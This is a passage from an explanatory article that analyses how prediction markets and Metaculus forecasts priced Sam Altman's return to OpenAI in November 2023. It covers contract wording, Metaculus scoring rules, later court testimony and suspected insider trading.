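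Traders on Kalshi were also unsure that Altman would return. By Kalshi's own account, his contract hovered near 60 cents for most of Monday evening and Tuesday morning, reached 88 cents on Tuesday afternoon, and stood at 76 cents before the return became official. *Betting on Sam Altman*, a newsletter by Gutierrez and O'Malley sent out that Tuesday, gives 59% in the morning and 78% late in the afternoon. A price of 76 cents implies almost one chance in four that the job would go to someone else or to nobody. The drop from 88 to 76 cents cut the odds from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1, so traders had become much less confident by the last price before the deal.

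It isn't clear what caused Tuesday's spike. In an update that day, Porter and colleagues described calmer negotiations in which everyone was trying to be reasonable, but said it wasn't clear they would lead to a return. Kalshi's traders were more optimistic. Leaks from the talks could explain some of that optimism, although Kalshi's rules banned trading by anyone with inside information and by employees of OpenAI, whose word settled the contract. Manifold's users were more relaxed about insiders. One joked that it was worth losing a few mana on No to find out who the insiders were.

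In its article, Kalshi saw "the same pattern" in its market on whether Altman would start a new company, which traded between 7 and 9 cents on Tuesday. On Sunday night, Polymarket's traders had put 24% on an announcement of a new company within days. But Kalshi's contract came later and excluded the Microsoft job, so its traders were again answering an easier question than those who bet over the weekend.

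### Why the prices are not interchangeable

On Monday evening Kalshi's price was near 60%, while Polymarket's had been around 50% that afternoon and reached 55% overnight. Traders on the two markets may have had the same beliefs about Altman's return despite the different prices, because the contracts had different deadlines. Polymarket's required him to return by the end of 2023, while Kalshi's allowed another year. Manifold's depended on who held the job at the end of 2024.

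Suppose a trader assumed that any return would be to the permanent job, and divided the possibilities as follows. The percentages are invented to show how one set of beliefs leads to three prices.

| What happens | Chance | Polymarket | Kalshi | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns in 2023 and is still chief executive at the end of 2024 | 45% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He returns in 2023 but leaves for good before the end of 2024 | 7% | Yes | Yes | No |
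| He returns in 2024 as the next permanent chief executive and stays | 8% | No | Yes | Yes |
| He does not return by the end of 2024 | 40% | No | No | No |
| **Fair price** | | **52%** | **60%** | **53%** |

The trader would pay up to 52 cents on Polymarket and 60 on Kalshi, almost the same gap as on Monday evening. Manifold's price would be close to Polymarket's, but only because the chance of a short-lived return nearly equals the chance of a late one. News that the talks had failed but the staff still wanted Altman back would lower Polymarket's price more than the other two. News that he would return immediately, but only as interim chief executive for six months, would probably raise Polymarket's price and lower the other two, because Kalshi's rules excluded interim appointments and he would leave before Manifold's date.

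After the deal for Altman's return, CoinDesk reported that Xinako, who had paid an average of 65 cents for Yes, was up 50%, and that another trader who had paid 46 cents was up 114%. Both figures imply a price of about 98 cents within two and a half hours of the deal. On Manifold, one user asked why the price after the deal was 93% and not above 95%. Others replied that the end of 2024 was a long way off, and that Altman could rejoin the company and leave again within a year.

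## How the forecasts scored and what forecasters could have known

In November 2023, the month OpenAI fired Altman, Metaculus changed how it scored forecasts. Its old points system had combined a forecast's accuracy with how it compared to other people's forecasts. The new system scored these separately, with a baseline score for accuracy and a peer score for the comparison. Metaculus said in its announcement that one aim was for people to score best by forecasting what they truly believe.

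### How the two scores work

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a formula that simplifies to:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and each halving of p lowers the score by 100 points, so 25% scores −100. The table shows how some of the market prices from the crisis would score under this formula if treated as Metaculus forecasts of Altman's return.

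| Forecast of a return | log₂ p | Baseline score at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | +99 |
| 88% (Kalshi's high on Tuesday) | −0.18 | +82 |
| 55% (Polymarket early on Tuesday) | −0.86 | +14 |
| 18% (Polymarket's low on Monday) | −2.47 | −147 |
| 10% (Polymarket on Sunday night) | −3.32 | −232 |

Forecasters lose far more points for a confident mistake than they gain for a confident success, which discourages exaggeration. In Metaculus' example, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect 28 points by forecasting 80%, but only 21 by forecasting 90%.

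A forecaster's peer score is 100 × (ln p − ln g), where ln is the natural logarithm, p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and g is the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities for it. If three people had put Altman's return at 60%, 40% and 30%, their peer scores would have been about +55, −6 and −49. These add up to zero, as peer scores always do. The community prediction can still have a positive peer score because a median usually beats most of the forecasts that go into it.

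Metaculus averages both scores over the planned life of the question. On three of the questions about the crisis, the community's scores were very different:

| Question | Planned life | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns before 2026 | About 774 days | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Majority of the board leaves before December 2023 | 10 days | 75.6 | 8.9 |
| Altman and Brockman start or join a rival before 2025 | 409 days | 96.3 | 33.1 |

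The median baseline score on Metaculus was 17 at the time, so the community appears to have done very well on the question about the rival company. It appears to have done little better than a coin flip on Altman's return, even though its final forecast of a return was 99%.

### Why a forecast of 99% scored 0.6

The score of 0.6 is low almost entirely because it is averaged over the question's full 774 days, with the days after resolution counted as zeros. It amounts to about 464 points in total, which a correct forecast of 99% would earn in less than five days.

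If the question had stayed open until the end of 2025, the community would have had a very high score, about 97, even if it had forecast 10% for the first four days and 99% for the other 770.

The archived page doesn't show the community prediction before the deal, but the total of 464 points also allows a rough estimate of it. Suppose the deal came four days after the question opened, the forecast then went straight to 99%, and Metaculus resolved the question seven days later, on 29 November. The community would have earned about 690 points in that last week, so it would have had to lose about 226 points during the crisis. A steady forecast of 34% would have lost about that much.

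| Question resolved | Points earned after the deal | Points earned before it | Equivalent steady forecast before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days after the deal | 197 | 267 | 79% |
| 5 days after | 493 | −29 | 48% |
| 7 days after | 690 | −226 | 34% |

Rounding in the published score could move the estimates in the last column by about six points either way, and they would be higher if the community forecast rose slowly to 99% after the deal. The first row looks unlikely because known Polymarket prices were between 10% and 55% for most of Monday and early Tuesday. A resolution five to seven days after the deal fits better. It would mean that the Metaculus community, like the markets, was quite unsure whether Altman would return.

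The score of 75.6 on the board question also depended on when Metaculus resolved it. Even a perfect forecaster would have needed more than seven and a half of the ten days to reach that score, so Metaculus must have kept scoring forecasts for most of the week after the deal. If Metaculus had resolved the question on the day of the deal, the score could not have been much above 30.

The question about a rival company ran to its planned end and scored 96.3, the same as a steady forecast of about 97.5% for No would have scored. Most of that score came from 2024, when it was easy to see that Altman and Brockman were staying at OpenAI. If the community had spent two days of the crisis at 90% for Yes, that would have lowered the score by only about 1.6 points.

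Metaculus gives a peer score of 33.1 for the same question, which means that the community typically gave No about 1.4 times the geometric mean of the probabilities in the other forecasts. If one forecaster in ten had put No at 3% when Microsoft announced the jobs and never updated, that alone would be enough to explain the gap.

### Why early answers count for so little

Metaculus counts zeros after an early resolution to stop forecasters from exploiting questions that can only resolve early in one direction, though this seems unfair to people who got the answer right. Its documentation gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired on the spot. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards.

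Without the zeros, Alex could score higher by forecasting 99% this week. If they lost their job, the question would end at once with a nearly perfect score. If they kept it, they could lower their forecast to 5%, and the mistake would be diluted over the rest of the year. Metaculus calculates that this strategy would earn 68 points on average, compared with 36 for honest forecasting. With the zeros, honest forecasting would earn 56 and the strategy 48.

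The question about Altman's return had the same structure. It could resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end of 2025. Without the zeros, everyone should have forecast a very high chance of a return during the first week, whatever they believed.

The drawback is that forecasts made during the crisis barely affected scores. A perfect forecast from 18 to 29 November would have added about 1.4 points, because those eleven days were only 1.4% of the question's planned duration. A forecast held at 10% for the four days before the deal would have subtracted 1.2 points. The current version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a "spot" score, which avoids this dilution by using only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. But a spot score for Saturday would not measure how forecasters responded to Sunday's news.

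### Were the low forecasts mistakes?

On Sunday night, Polymarket's traders gave Altman a 10% chance of returning. Their lowest estimate on Monday was 18%. He was back in charge by Wednesday morning, but that alone doesn't show that they should have expected it.

Forecasters arguably should have expected Altman's return. OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave, and by Sunday many of them were publicly supporting Altman. Its investors wanted him back, and it relied on Microsoft for computing power. The board had four members, so Altman needed only two to change sides to split it evenly. Shear had no following at the company. A forecaster who considered each side's leverage might have concluded that the board would have to give in.

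Sutskever's later explanation for changing sides supports that argument. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

But the board had missed two deadlines, hired a replacement and issued a statement standing by its decision. Forecasters who had believed the optimistic leaks on Saturday had just been proved wrong. Forecasters couldn't see the talks, but evidence from Musk v. Altman suggests that the talks looked just as bad from the inside. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought that lawsuit over the company's shift towards making money, and the case made many private messages public. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026 after a jury sided with OpenAI.

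Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* describes 78 texts between Altman and Murati, who was in contact with the board on Sunday night. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, Murati replied, "Directionally very bad". Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and Murati said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. At one point Altman offered to walk away.

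Field puts the "very bad" message at around 2:30 a.m. on Monday but gives no time zone. Altman went on to ask who the new chief executive would be, and the press had named Shear before midnight in New York, so the time can't be Eastern or Pacific. It is probably UTC, which would make it 9:30 p.m. Eastern on Sunday. If so, almost two hours before news broke of Shear's appointment, the interim chief executive told Altman that the directors were convinced he had to go.

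Murati may have been too pessimistic, since directors in a negotiation have good reason to sound immovable. Her expectations had also swung as sharply as Polymarket's price. Early on Monday, she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign", since Sutskever had signed the letter. Scott asked whether it was for real this time. The board did not give way until Tuesday night, and D'Angelo never resigned.

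### How the talks could have failed

The argument from leverage assumes that the directors cared most about keeping OpenAI intact. A threat to destroy the company would be much weaker against a director who thought that outcome could be acceptable, and at least one, Toner, may have thought so. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever recalls executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner answering that it would be consistent.

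Forecasters didn't know that the board also considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, and that Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Drew wrote in The Information that this could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge. Sutskever opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, so a merger was probably never close. Sutskever didn't know which company had approached the other first, and he was recalling the views of former opponents two years later.

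Altman could have ended the talks too. On Sunday, according to Field, Altman and Nadella turned down an arrangement that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept, and told him they needed to prepare a "plan b". Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury the board had asked for his return the morning after firing him, and that he "almost didn't come back" because he was so upset. Altman had an interest in presenting his return as a sacrifice, but the rejected arrangement shows that a deal needed more than the board's agreement.

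Nadella's testimony suggests the Microsoft jobs were a serious fallback as well as a source of pressure. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from founding a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Traders therefore had some reason to lower the odds of Altman's return when Microsoft announced the jobs.

On this evidence, 10% was probably too low on Sunday night but not unreasonable. Monday's 18% is harder to defend if traders had already seen Sutskever's apology and the staff letter, which both strengthened Altman's bargaining position. A forecast that low would have been even harder to defend on Metaculus, where Altman had two more years to return if the talks collapsed.

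Sutskever hadn't seen the staff revolt coming either. The deposition quotes a Wall Street Journal article that said he had expected employees to cheer the firing. He denied that, but admitted he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". An outsider who predicted on Friday that almost the whole company would threaten to leave would have understood the staff better than a director who had worked with them for years.

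### What a single outcome can show

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Altman's return was one event, so it can't show whether Polymarket's traders were well calibrated.

The outcome is some evidence against the traders, though. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that events priced like this one happen 10% of the time or 40% of the time. A Yes is four times as likely in the second case, so after seeing it they should think it 80% likely that the traders were too pessimistic. But the outcome is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because people remember this price because Altman returned, and they rarely write about fired chief executives whose chances fell to 10% and who stayed fired.

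Perfect forecasters would sometimes produce a similar graph. If 180 questions all start at 50%, about where Manifold's market stood over the weekend, 90 of them should resolve Yes. If prices move in small steps, 100 of the 180 should fall to 10% at some point, including the 90 that resolve No and ten that recover and resolve Yes. So about one in nine of the questions that resolve Yes would have dipped to 10% first. The path on Altman's return was unusual, but it doesn't prove that the traders made a mistake.

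A proper test would need many questions. If 100 independent events were each forecast at 10%, ten should happen, give or take three, so 20 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. The other questions about the crisis don't help much, because the same deal brought Altman back, removed most of the board and kept him from joining Microsoft. Metaculus reduces the weight of closely related questions in its tournaments for a similar reason.

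### Did insiders move the prices?

Some of the people who knew about the talks may have been betting on prediction markets. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events, according to a 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. One was a bet on Altman's return, placed from a new Polymarket account two days after his firing. It made more than $16,000, and the account never bet again. OpenAI fired the employee in the headline over their use of confidential information but didn't reveal which trades were involved, so there is no known link to that bet.

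How much the bet could have moved the market depends on when the trader placed it that Sunday. At 50 cents a contract, a $16,000 profit required a $16,000 stake, about 8% of all the money traded by early Tuesday. At 10 cents, it required less than $1,800.

A new account that makes one large, successful bet is suspicious, but it could belong to an outsider who got lucky and cashed out. People who search for suspicious winners will miss similar accounts that lost. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) reports that a trader whose winning election bets had attracted suspicion had a broader betting history, which suggested other explanations. The same problem came up when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026. *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (The Defiant, 2026) reports that 16 newly funded accounts made about $350,000,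 but public records don't establish whether they had inside information.

Inside knowledge may not have favoured a bet on Altman that Sunday, because anyone who had seen Murati's messages in the evening had good reason to bet against him. If such people were trading, they would have pushed the price down before the public knew about Shear, making the market look quicker to react than its ordinary traders were. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so someone could check for heavy selling between 9:30 p.m. Eastern and the first reports of Shear's appointment, shortly after 11:16. Heavy selling wouldn't prove that insiders were trading, though, because everyone could see by then that the board had let a second deadline pass.
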